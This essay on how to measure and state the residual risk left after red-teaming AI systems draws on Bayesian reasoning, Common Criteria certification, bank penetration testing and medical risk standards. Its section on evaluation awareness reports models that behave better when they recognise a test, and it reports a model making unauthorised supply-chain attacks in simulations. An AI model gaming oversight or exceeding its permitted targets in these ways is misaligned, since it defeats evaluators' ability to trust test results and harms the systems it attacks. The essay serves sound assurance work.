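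Testers can avoid the extrapolation by measuring repeated attempts directly. In one of the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets *n* attempts and adjusts its strategy to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. If a report plots this pass rate against *n*, a manager can look up the rate for the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

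A per-attempt rate is still useful for judging an improvement. On OpenAI's automated tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks that the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If the attempts were independent, this gain of less than four percentage points would raise the number of tries an attacker needs for an even chance of success from about 18 to about 330.

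### The chance that a serious flaw is still there

A manager may care less about a rate than about whether the agent still has a serious flaw at all. The answer depends on how likely a flaw was before the search and how good the search was. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a serious flaw exists, and let *d* be the chance that the testing would find it if it does. A clean search can come about in two ways. Either the flaw exists and the testers missed it, with probability *p*(1 − *d*), or there is no flaw, with probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flaw exists after a clean search is

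*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the managers think a serious flaw is 90% likely, and two weeks of testing had an even chance of finding it if it existed. If the testing found nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 90% to about 82% (0.45 / 0.55).

| Chance that testing finds the flaw (*d*) | Flaw remains, if 90% likely before | Flaw remains, if 50% likely before |
|---|---|---|
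| 50% | 82% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 9% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% |

A 90% starting estimate of the chance that a new model has a flaw isn't unreasonable. In Gray Swan's November contest, people broke even the hardest of the 24 models in the published ranking. Finding no flaw would lower the estimate from 90% to 5% only if the testing had a 99.4% chance of finding a flaw that was there, which no red team could honestly claim.

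A clean search multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the chance that the search would have found the flaw if it existed. If *d* is 50%, the odds halve. In Kaur's calculation, a reproduced finding can multiply the odds by 20, so a manager usually learns much more from one reproduced finding than from one clean report.

A second search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a flaw only if it could have found one that the first search missed. If that probability was 90% before testing, and two independent teams each had an even chance of finding an existing flaw, it falls to 69% when neither finds one. If the second team repeats the first team's methods, the probability stays near the 82% reached after the first search, however many hours the second team adds.

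*p* is a guess, and a developer keen to launch may guess low. The rule of three needs no such guess, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against falling back on it. The paper also argues against starting assumptions meant to express complete ignorance, because they can give conflicting answers. For example, after the 300 clean messages, an analyst who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would give a fraudster with 100 tries a 25% chance of success. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "ignorant" assumption, gives about 13%. The 63% from the rule of three is the worst case that the data leave open, so a manager who used it to forecast losses would probably expect too many. The paper advises that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use all the available information. For a red-team report, that means stating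 *p*, the reasons for it, and the result for at least one less optimistic value.

### Planting flaws to measure the search

Testers can roughly measure *d* by searching for flaws planted on purpose. The shop's engineers could copy the refund agent and weaken the copy in ten places. They might remove one instruction from the system prompt, turn off the fraud filter for messages in Portuguese, or undo an old repair. The red team then attacks the copy without knowing what the engineers changed. If it finds six of the ten flaws, the estimate of *d* is 60%.

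The estimate is rough because ten flaws are a small sample. With six found out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from 26% to 88%. If a serious flaw was 90% likely at the start, a clean search of the real agent would lower that probability to between 52% and 87%. Even finding all ten would support only a lower limit of 74% for *d*, by the same formula as for the clean retest. With *d* at that limit, a clean search would lower the 90% probability only to 70%.

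The planted flaws also have to resemble the real ones. Engineers can only plant what they can think of, and the red team may well think of the same things. Real flaws that survive until release are likely to be harder to find, so the measured *d* will usually be too high. The shop can reduce this problem by planting flaws that outsiders found in earlier versions and that the current testers have never seen. It can't use planted flaws to learn about classes of attack that nobody has thought of, because engineers can't plant them.

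Copies like these sometimes arise by accident. SecureBio caught one when a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none of its DNA-screening requests. One detection of one flaw is too little to estimate *d*, but it shows that the benchmark could detect a failure of that kind. A clean result would be much weaker evidence if the test had never caught anything.

Planting flaws takes time, and the engineers have to make sure that no planted flaw reaches customers. But a team that tests one product after another can spread this work over many reports, and it gradually builds a record of how often it finds the planted flaws.

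### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers who build computers for aircraft met these limits decades ago. Their usual target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Two papers from 1993 argued that nobody could show by testing that software met this target: Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

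The argument is based mainly on the rule of three. To support a failure rate of one in a billion hours, testers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 34 years, by which time the aircraft would be obsolete. After a single failure, the testers would have to fix the fault and start again with the new version.

Littlewood and Strigini also use a Bayesian argument to show that if an observer with no strong prior opinion watches a system run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. By this reasoning, 1,000 hours of red-teaming without a successful attack would give a model an even chance of withstanding the next 1,000 hours of similar attack, and about a 1% chance of withstanding the next 100,000. Much higher confidence would have to come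 from something other than the test.

Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can multiply the failure rates of redundant programs only if the programs fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and the system fails only when all three do, independence would give a failure rate of one in a billion. But to check for independence, engineers would have to observe all three failing at once, which is the rare event whose probability they want to estimate. In earlier experiments, separately written programs had tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. The same problem arises when AI developers multiply the failure rates of a model's refusals, its classifiers and its monitoring.

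Both papers are about what observation can establish, but engineers also have other evidence, such as mathematical proof and knowledge of the design. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) later developed one way to use such evidence. A very simple program may contain no faults, and if an assessor has good grounds for being 90% sure of that, the program has at least a 90% chance of running for any number of hours without failure. The code that enforces the shop's $150 limit might be simple enough for this argument. A language model isn't, which is a good reason to put the limit in the code and not in the model's instructions.

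Most releases don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. If a shop can tolerate one wrongful refund in 10,000 conversations, 30,000 test conversations without one would support the claim that the system meets that limit, and a program can run them in a few days. This works for accidental errors, but it works against fraudsters only if the test conversations resemble what they will try.

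Developers can also collect evidence from real use by releasing a product to a few people first, then to more if the record is good. This is sensible for refunds, but for a harm that must not happen even once, the evidence arrives too late. Years without an attack are some evidence that the rate is low. Geer (2015), in a column on computer security, recalls the popular version of this argument, that if a "digital Pearl Harbor" were likely, "it would have happened by now". But by the rule of three, 20 years without such an attack are compatible with a rate of roughly one every seven years, and this calculation assumes that attackers don't improve.

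The two papers' argument therefore holds for the worst harms, such as help with a weapon that could kill thousands. A red-team report can show that the safeguards resisted a certain amount of effort. If a release memo claims a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and cites only the red team, the cited evidence does not support that number.

### When the model recognises the test

Using test results to predict behaviour in deployment assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Aircraft software does, but a language model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. If so, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves in deployment.

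Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI points out that this reasoning is harmless in itself, and reserves the term "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on it in a way that undermines what the test result was supposed to mean. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

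*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, describes a test of whether models given difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues in response that the situation was contrived and that the model reasoned about its grading in half of the runs.

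The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a different ranking, with Astra carrying out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute had turned off the classifiers meant to block such activity, and other language models simulated everything Astra saw. The simulation makes this result hard to interpret too, because a model that notices it might consider the attacks harmless. Still, a manager who had seen only the 0% would have misjudged how far it generalised. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its limitations, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

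Evaluation awareness reduces the effective number of tests. Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. Suppose a model behaves well in 300 tests and shows signs of awareness in 41% of them. If it would have behaved well in those tests regardless of how it behaves when unaware, only the other 177 count, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to 1.7%. This correction is modest, but it is valid only if the model's written reasoning reveals every case of awareness.

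The GPT-6.2 system card gives reason to doubt that a model's reasoning will show whether it recognised a test. The card's opening list of main points, which Mowshowitz reproduces, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. According to a passage from the card quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), the new model can also do harder tasks than its predecessors without any visible reasoning. Recognising a test is presumably easier than many of those tasks, so GPT-6.2 Astra may notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. If it recognised all 300 tests, the clean result would be no evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

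Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume future Astra models will always detect tests. That goes further than the card's finding, since a rise in visible signs of test awareness doesn't mean the model always identifies tests correctly. A model may also treat ordinary work as a possible test, and then its good behaviour in tests would carry over to that work.

Models that behave well because they suspect a test are a less serious problem for jailbreak tests than for tests of what a model does on its own initiative. A criminal's request for help with a weapon looks much like a red-teamer's, so a model that refuses one because it suspects a test will probably refuse the other. Testers find it much harder to imitate the situation of an agent left alone with a company's servers for a week, so a model is more likely to tell that test from real use.

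OpenAI's most convincing evidence on this point comes from a simulation built on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks should be harder to recognise as tests than an invented temptation, but they also offer fewer opportunities to do something terrible. A report that relies on clean behaviour should include how realistic the scenarios were, how often the model showed signs of recognising them as tests, and how its behaviour in those runs compared with the rest. If a model misbehaves in 4% of the runs where it shows no suspicion and in none of the others, the managers should plan for a rate of at least 4%.

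## What security certification asks of attack testing

Certification laboratories test whether a product resists attackers up to a stated strength. Like red teams, they can't prove that it has no flaws. Since the 1990s they have tested under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, passport chips and payment terminals. Countries that belong to its recognition arrangement accept one another's certificates.

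### The security target, the laboratory and the certifier

An evaluation starts with a security target, a document that sets out the security requirements for one product. Suppose a manufacturer wants a certificate for an electronic lock that the online shop may fit to its parcel lockers. In the security target, the manufacturer might claim that nobody standing at the lockers can extract the lock's master key. It would also state assumptions, such as that installers are honest, so the evaluators would not test what a bribed installer could do. For common types of product, the manufacturer can start from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for the whole category.

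*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* sets the rules for the EUCC, the EU's version of the scheme. According to *One year of EUCC* by atsec, which runs a certification body, the older national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since March 2026.

Manufacturers may not assess their own products under the EUCC. An accredited laboratory tests the product and writes a technical report with its findings, verdicts and reasons. A certification body then checks that the report fits the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly, and it issues a certificate only if neither it nor the laboratory objects. This second check is important because the manufacturer hires the laboratory, and a laboratory that was lenient with a client would still have to justify its verdict to the certification body.

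The certificate must state whether it covers all or part of the product, and it normally lasts no more than five years. The manufacturer promises to advertise the product as certified only within that scope and to sell only products "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory tested. A certified part could be built into an insecure product, so buyers should not judge risk by the certificate alone, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* warns.

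### The vulnerability analysis, step by step

The part of the evaluation that deals with attacks, AVA_VAN (vulnerability analysis), has five levels. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require the product to resist attackers with Basic attack potential, and the next three levels raise this to Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. EUCC certificates are "substantial" at the first two levels and "high" at the other three.

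Evaluators follow the CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which comes from the board that maintains the Common Criteria. ISO (2026) published a revised edition in May, but the EUCC rules, as amended in December 2025, refer to the 2022 one. At AVA_VAN.2 the work goes roughly like this:

1. The evaluators check that the product has the configuration described in the security target, and that somebody has installed it properly.
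2. They search public sources for known weaknesses. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the search should include conference papers and university theses.
3. They read the developer's design documents and guess where flaws might be. They consider ways to bypass the security functions, tamper with them, attack them directly, eavesdrop on them or exploit a user's mistakes. Then they rank the guesses by how likely the flaw is, how difficult it would be to exploit and how much control it would give an attacker.
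4. They list the flaws worth testing and record why they dropped any others, for example because the product will stand in a locked room.
5. They write instructions for each test, in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it and get an equivalent result.
6. They run the tests. They may improvise, but they have to write down what they did, and they should investigate any unexpected result.
7. They decide whether an attacker of the claimed class could exploit any of the flaws. If so, the product fails.
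8. They report how much testing they did, in what configuration and how deeply. For every flaw they give its source, the requirement it breaks, and the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need.

Careful AI red teams already do most of this, but they are less likely to do the third and fourth steps. Many outside testers have no design documents, so they guess at the design from the model's replies. Few reports list the attacks that the team considered and dropped. Such a list would help a manager distinguish attacks the team ruled out for a reason from attacks nobody thought of.

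### Scoring an attack on the parcel lock

The methodology turns the difficulty of an attack into points. Suppose an electronics expert buys three second-hand locks, measures how much power they draw while checking codes, and works out the master key after three weeks. The expert also needs an installation manual that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement. With the key, the expert can open a locker in a minute.

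| Factor | Range of points | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Two weeks to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few insiders) | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Easy: under a day, fewer than ten locks | 1 |
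| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | | **18** |

A second table converts the total into a class of attack and shows which levels the product can still meet:

| Points needed for a successful attack | Attack potential | Levels the product can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
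| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

The attack scores 18 points, so it requires Moderate attack potential. If the manufacturer claimed AVA_VAN.3, the lock can still pass, because that level only requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers. If the manufacturer claimed AVA_VAN.4, the lock fails even if it withstood 50 other attacks, because one successful attack within the claimed class is enough.

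The points are less exact than they look. CCMB acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also warns that several flaws together can justify a lower rating than any one of them would alone, because one may make another easier to exploit.

The worked example in the 2022 text contains a small scoring error. A terminal accepts pass numbers of four to six digits, with no repeated digits or simple sequences. In the worst case, the user picks four digits, leaving 5,040 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities. An attacker can try 60 an hour, so finding the right one takes 2,513 tries on average, or about 42 hours. The 2022 text scores this as 1 point and calls it below Basic. By its own tables, the score should be 2, with one point for time and one for easy access, and anything from 0 to 9 is Basic. The one-point difference doesn't change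 the verdict, but two laboratories evidently could reach different totals for the same attack, which would matter if the total were near a boundary between ratings.

The example is still useful for AI because it converts a small chance of success into time. Suppose a refund trick works once in 50 tries and each try takes 20 minutes. A fraudster would need about 17 hours on average to succeed. The agent gets no points if the fraudster works through the night and one point otherwise. On this scale, a 2% success rate earns the agent almost no credit, though it may look reassuring in a report.

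### Flaws beyond the claimed attacker

If the lock passes at AVA_VAN.3, it still has the flaw. Under the methodology, the flaw is a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that an attacker of the claimed class can't exploit in the product's intended environment. The laboratory must describe the flaw and give its scores in the technical report, but the flaw doesn't prevent certification.

The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) repeats the general rule that evaluators are not expected to test for attacks beyond the claimed class. A certified product may therefore have no reported residual vulnerabilities only because nobody looked for them.

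Red teams could adopt the reporting rule without adopting the permission to stop looking for attacks. If three experts needed two months to jailbreak a model, a developer may reasonably decide that petty criminals won't manage it, but the report should still include the jailbreak and how much effort it took. If the jailbreak enabled a harm such as help with a biological weapon, the managers would want to know about it regardless of which class of attacker the developer had claimed to resist.

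Flaws that the surroundings make harmless need similar care. If patrols would catch anyone who spent two weeks at the lockers, an attack that takes two weeks there counts as impossible. An AI developer could similarly argue that it closes suspicious accounts before a long attack succeeds. The strength of either argument depends on the evidence that the patrols or account checks work.

### When the product changes

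*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, adopted in December 2025, distinguishes two kinds of change to a certified product. A minor change, such as correcting a typing error in the manual, does not harm the assurance that the certificate expresses, and the certificate can continue without a new evaluation. A major change may harm that assurance and should lead to a re-evaluation. Several minor changes can add up to a major one.

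Repairing an exploitable flaw counts as a major change. The repair should make the product safer, but the European Commission points out that bug fixes can have unpredictable effects. AI developers have good reason to take the same view. Under this rule, GPT-6.2 Astra would have gone back to the testing laboratory after OpenAI adjusted its refusal boundaries.

A certificate can also lose its basis when the product stays the same. Suppose somebody posts instructions and free software for the attack on the lock, so that a layman can do it in an afternoon with an ordinary laptop. The points for time, expertise, knowledge and equipment drop to zero, the total falls from 18 to 1, and the lock no longer meets any level. The certification body can order a reassessment. If the lock fails, the body withdraws the certificate and possibly issues another with a different scope. Published tools always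 count against a product in this scheme, but they can make a jailbreak look less severe if the rating measures what the jailbreak adds to tools that are already public.

New attacks can appear during an evaluation. The Swedish certifier asks evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if it is at least 30 days old when they finish the final report. An AI red team could do the equivalent in an hour or two by trying the latest public jailbreaks on the launch candidate just before release.

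### Testing banks without a pass mark

The EU requires its large banks to undergo a different kind of attack test. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms that the authorities select must undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years. The testers imitate real criminals or hostile states and attack the live systems that serve the bank's customers. The European Central Bank (ECB) is the responsible authority for the biggest banks, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). A bank that follows TIBER-EU, the ECB's framework for running these tests, also meets DORA's testing requirements.

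The red team bases its test plan on a report on likely attackers. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, according to *DORA TLPT*, an unofficial online guide. The red team then has four weeks to write its report. The bank's defenders, the blue team, write their own account of what they noticed. The two teams replay the attack together, and the reports and the replay inform a summary and a remediation plan.

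The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) asks for much that AI reports tend to leave out. The summary should list the targets the red team failed to reach as well as those it reached, every deviation from the plan, and what the defenders detected. It should trace each successful attack to its root cause and link that cause to a planned repair and its priority. It should also disclose any "leg-ups", meaning help given to testers who got stuck. For example, if the testers can't break into a bank's systems within a few weeks, they may be given a staff login so they can find out what an intruder could do inside. Turning off an AI model's classifiers serves the same purpose, so a red-team report has to disclose that too.

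The authority signs an attestation at the end of the test. The model text in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) confirms that the bank took part and that the test followed the requirements, but it does not assess the bank's defences. A bank whose defenders missed the entire attack could receive the same attestation as one that caught the testers on the first day.

Because a bank can't fail the test, it has less reason to exclude its weakest systems or argue to downgrade every finding. But this works only because an authority sees the results and the bank has to plan repairs. If an AI developer published a similar attestation with no authority behind it, the attestation would show that the test was genuine but not what it found. A release memo should not cite such an attestation as evidence that the model is safe.

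### What would carry over to AI

The most useful idea to borrow from security certification is naming the class of attacker a model should resist. If a developer claims that a model resists one expert working for a month with an ordinary account, everyone can agree when an attack has disproved the claim. A claim that the model is "robust to jailbreaks" can't be disproved, because the developer can always say that a successful attacker was unusually skilled.

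The existing table would set a demanding standard for a chatbot. Anyone can reach it from home with standard equipment, and public information is often enough, so three of the five factors usually score zero. An expert contributes 6 points, and the rest has to come from time:

| Time an expert needs for a jailbreak | Total points | Highest level the chatbot could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two weeks | 6–8 | None |
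| Two weeks to two months | 10–13 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Two to four months | 16–19 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Four to six months | 21–23 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| More than six months | 25 | AVA_VAN.5 |

A developer that reliably closes attackers' accounts could claim extra points for a narrower window of opportunity, but the total would drop to about zero once a working prompt appeared on a public forum. The table also counts elapsed time while giving almost no weight to the number of people involved. A jailbreak that thousands of people find together in a week scores the same as one that a single person finds in a week. That may be a fair way to rate the product, since crowds do attack popular chatbots, but a version of the table for AI would need an explicit rule for scoring crowds.

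Independent laboratories would also work for AI red-teaming, as would certifiers who check the laboratories' work. The certifiers may be the more valuable of the two, because outside organisations such as SecureBio already test models, but nobody is responsible for checking that their conclusions follow from their evidence. Developers can also still choose which testers to invite.

The third thing to borrow is a claim with stated limits. For the refund agent, the shop could claim that version 14, with the fraud filter on, resists a proficient attacker who has a customer account, public information and up to two weeks. The claim would lapse after three months and would not cover dishonest sellers or uploaded photographs. These limits make the claim specific enough for a manager to act on and for a later red team to refute.

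### What would not carry over

The requirements in a security target have to be stable and clear enough for a laboratory to check. A requirement that the lock not reveal its key meets this standard. A requirement that the model give no harmful help is harder to check, because harmfulness is a matter of degree and people disagree about the cases in the middle. A developer could certify narrower properties, such as the $150 refund limit, but ordinary code can usually guarantee those.

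Even for conventional products, the specifications have needed extensive correction. In March 2026 the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) complained of "considerable complexity and practical difficulty" in applying the 2022 edition, because evaluators also had to consult a 263-page document of corrections.

A bigger obstacle is that new models sometimes come out only weeks apart. Customers would stop using the "strictly identical" product covered by a five-year certificate long before the certificate expired. A shorter evaluation is a partial answer. The European standard EN 17640, which iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) summarises, includes work estimates for each task so that a laboratory can plan an evaluation of fixed length. It also uses attack potential. A two-week evaluation would fit an AI release schedule, but it could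 hardly support a claim about attackers who have six months.

The third missing piece is an agreed catalogue of attacks. Smart-card evaluators have shared documents on how to apply attack potential to their products, and the EUCC requires laboratories to use them. For AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, the scheme allows certification only if the product falls into a field with such documents or has a suitable protection profile, unless a national authority approves the method in an exceptional case. As of December 2025, the only two such fields were smart cards and similar devices, and hardware devices with security boxes. A language model fits neither. Lists of AI attack techniques exist, but laboratories have not agreed on how difficult each technique is, and new techniques would quickly make any agreement outdated.

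### First steps towards certifying AI

Standards bodies are trying to close some of these gaps. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the international working group responsible for the standard, describes two AI projects in its *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026).

ISO/IEC 25959, still a working draft in March 2026, will define an attack-potential table for image recognition based on deep learning. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959* gives face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance as examples of its uses. Image recognition is a sensible place to start because a successful attack is easy to define, such as a door camera mistaking the attacker for an employee.

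The second project, ISO/IEC 26160, is broader. ISO describes it as AI-specific notes on the existing requirements and evaluation steps, plus security requirements for AI functions. A laboratory could eventually use these notes to determine what "a known state" means for a model, or when two prompts count as the same attack.

The working group has also doubted whether AI fits the standard's idea of a product. A separate study covers cases, including cloud services and AI, that may not match the usual model of an IT product installed on the customer's premises. In March the group extended the study by six months. One option is to redefine what an evaluation can cover. The users' forum put AI on the agenda of its April workshop as a possible subject for a new technical community, a group that writes protection profiles.

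This work is preparatory and does not yet give a laboratory a method for certifying a chatbot. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is closer to practice, since it sets a pass mark based on attacks. But FAR.AI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, while under the Common Criteria separate organisations do those jobs.

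## How to state the risk that remains

A certification laboratory that leaves a known flaw in a product has to describe the flaw and score the effort an attacker would need to exploit it. No such rule applies to an AI release memo, so its author may call the remaining risk "low" without giving any detail.

Residual risk comes from open findings, partial fixes and flaws nobody has found. A memo that covers only the open findings implies that the other two pose no risk.

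Testers can measure how often the attack in an open finding succeeds by repeating it and counting the successes. If they retest after a fix and the attack never succeeds, they can give only an upper limit on its success rate. For a flaw nobody has found, they have no attack to repeat, so a manager often learns more from evidence about what would limit the damage, such as a test of a daily cap on refunds.

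### How medical-device makers judge residual risk

Medical device manufacturers judge each residual risk by itself and then all of them together, following the risk-management standard ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019). The standard defines residual risk much as AI developers do, according to MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*.

An infusion pump, for example, feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The tube can get blocked, so the manufacturer adds an alarm, but a nurse might not hear it. The manufacturer then takes these steps:

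1. It compares this residual risk with acceptance criteria in its risk-management plan.
2. If the risk fails the criteria, it may weigh the risk against the pump's medical benefit.
3. It checks whether the alarm creates new risks. Staff may switch off an alarm that sounds too often, for instance.
4. It checks that it has dealt with every hazard it identified.
5. Before release, it evaluates the combined residual risk of the whole pump.

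The standard provides for the second step only when a single risk is unacceptable, but it requires the last step for every device (Outsourced Pharma, 2021). The plan must also set out the method and criteria for judging the overall risk. The consultancy Maven Profserv points out that these criteria may differ a lot from those for single risks.

Suppose a pump has 20 residual risks, each with a 0.1% chance of harming a patient in a given year, and the manufacturer accepts up to 0.2% for a single risk and 1% overall. Each risk is within the individual limit, but the chance that at least one of them causes harm is about 2% (1 − 0.999²⁰, if they are independent), which exceeds the overall limit.

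AI developers could copy the order of the steps. If the shop decides before testing that it can tolerate $20,000 a month in wrongful refunds, its managers can't easily decide afterwards that $30,000 is fine.

The arithmetic is harder to copy, because it suits accidental failures. Losses from random faults add up, but a fraudster picks the most profitable flaw and uses it repeatedly, so fixing the other 19 might hardly reduce the shop's losses.

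### A weak statement and a strong one

After the retest, the shop's managers might receive this statement about the refund agent:

> We have addressed the red team's main findings. The remaining risk is low and acceptable.

Or they might receive this one:

> A dishonest customer with an ordinary account and no inside knowledge could obtain refunds of up to $150 each. One known trick, which takes about 20 minutes, still works. It succeeded in 10 of 500 tries against the launch candidate, so its true success rate is probably between 1% and 4%. Last year's fraud records suggest 250 to 2,000 attempts a month, which would mean 3 to 80 wrongful refunds, costing about $400 to $12,000. The engineers have blocked the other known tricks, and 300 new variants all failed. An undiscovered flaw could still cost up to $4,000 before anyone notices. The payment system stops automatic refunds once they reach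 $2,000 in a calendar day, and finance staff check the refunds every morning and can switch the agent off. With one such incident, a bad month would cost $16,000, which is within the $20,000 limit set before testing. These figures assume that the trick stays private, that the fraud records are a fair guide to future attempts, and that the agent cannot read product pages or photographs, which nobody tested. The head of payments owns this risk. This statement expires on 30 September. The decision reopens earlier if the shop changes the model, the system prompt or the refund limit, if wrongful refunds exceed $3,000 in a week, or if the trick appears in public.

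The low end of the likelihood range is the product of the two low figures (1% of 250), and the high end is the product of the two high ones (4% of 2,000). The range is probably too wide, since the success rate and the number of attempts are unlikely to both be at their lowest or both at their highest. The success rate is uncertain by a factor of four and the number of attempts by a factor of eight, so the shop would learn more from a closer look at its fraud records than from another week of red-teaming.

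The $4,000 figure is twice the daily cap because a thief who starts in the evening can take $2,000 before midnight and another $2,000 after. Someone who wrote "capped at $2,000 a day" in an ordinary memo might not have noticed this.

The reopening events follow from the estimates. Losses of $3,000 in a week would be slightly above the top of the range, so some of the reasoning would have to be wrong. If the trick became public, the number of attempts could rise from 2,000 to 50,000.

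Even the strong statement omits the risk created by the safeguard, which the medical standard would cover. If a fraudster uses up the daily cap at 9 a.m., honest customers can't get automatic refunds until midnight.

### What the EU and California require

The shop can word its statement as it likes, but developers of the most capable models have legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains, but the Act's rules are binding and have applied since August 2025. The Act's original timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

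A developer that signs the code's Safety and Security chapter commits to setting criteria in advance for which risks it will accept, and to using them to decide whether to go ahead. The criteria use tiers of risk with built-in safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A safety margin sets the limit below the dangerous level to allow for measurement error. OpenAI describes one way to apply a margin in its governance framework. When it could not rule out that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, it has treated the model as if it had.

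The developer must also send a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The report covers how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks, as the law firm BCLP summarises in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for severe risks, has published a free template for the framework behind such reports.

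OpenAI has committed to updating its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risks. Its examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model, and a serious incident. Every six months, it will also consider whether to update the reports for its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception is convenient for the developer, but customers may keep using the older model long after the new one comes out.

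California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties: developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

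The published report must include the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments and outside evaluations, according to *Summary of SB 53* by the software company Onit. Developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets and security. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that it relies on transparency to keep developers accountable.

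The EU's regulator receives the detailed reasoning, while the public in California receives summaries. Neither arrangement lets a customer check a developer's claim about the risk that remains, though OpenAI also publishes details in its system cards.

Both sets of rules concern very large harms. OpenAI's framework, which serves both, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A shop's loss of $12,000 a month to refund fraud is far below that scale.

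Congress could still change the American part. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) presented OpenAI's case for mandatory national safety rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law.

### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published some of the industry's most detailed statements of residual risk, mainly about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) describes the risk that such a model would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, welcomed the report as the first thing like a safety case that any developer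 had made for a model.

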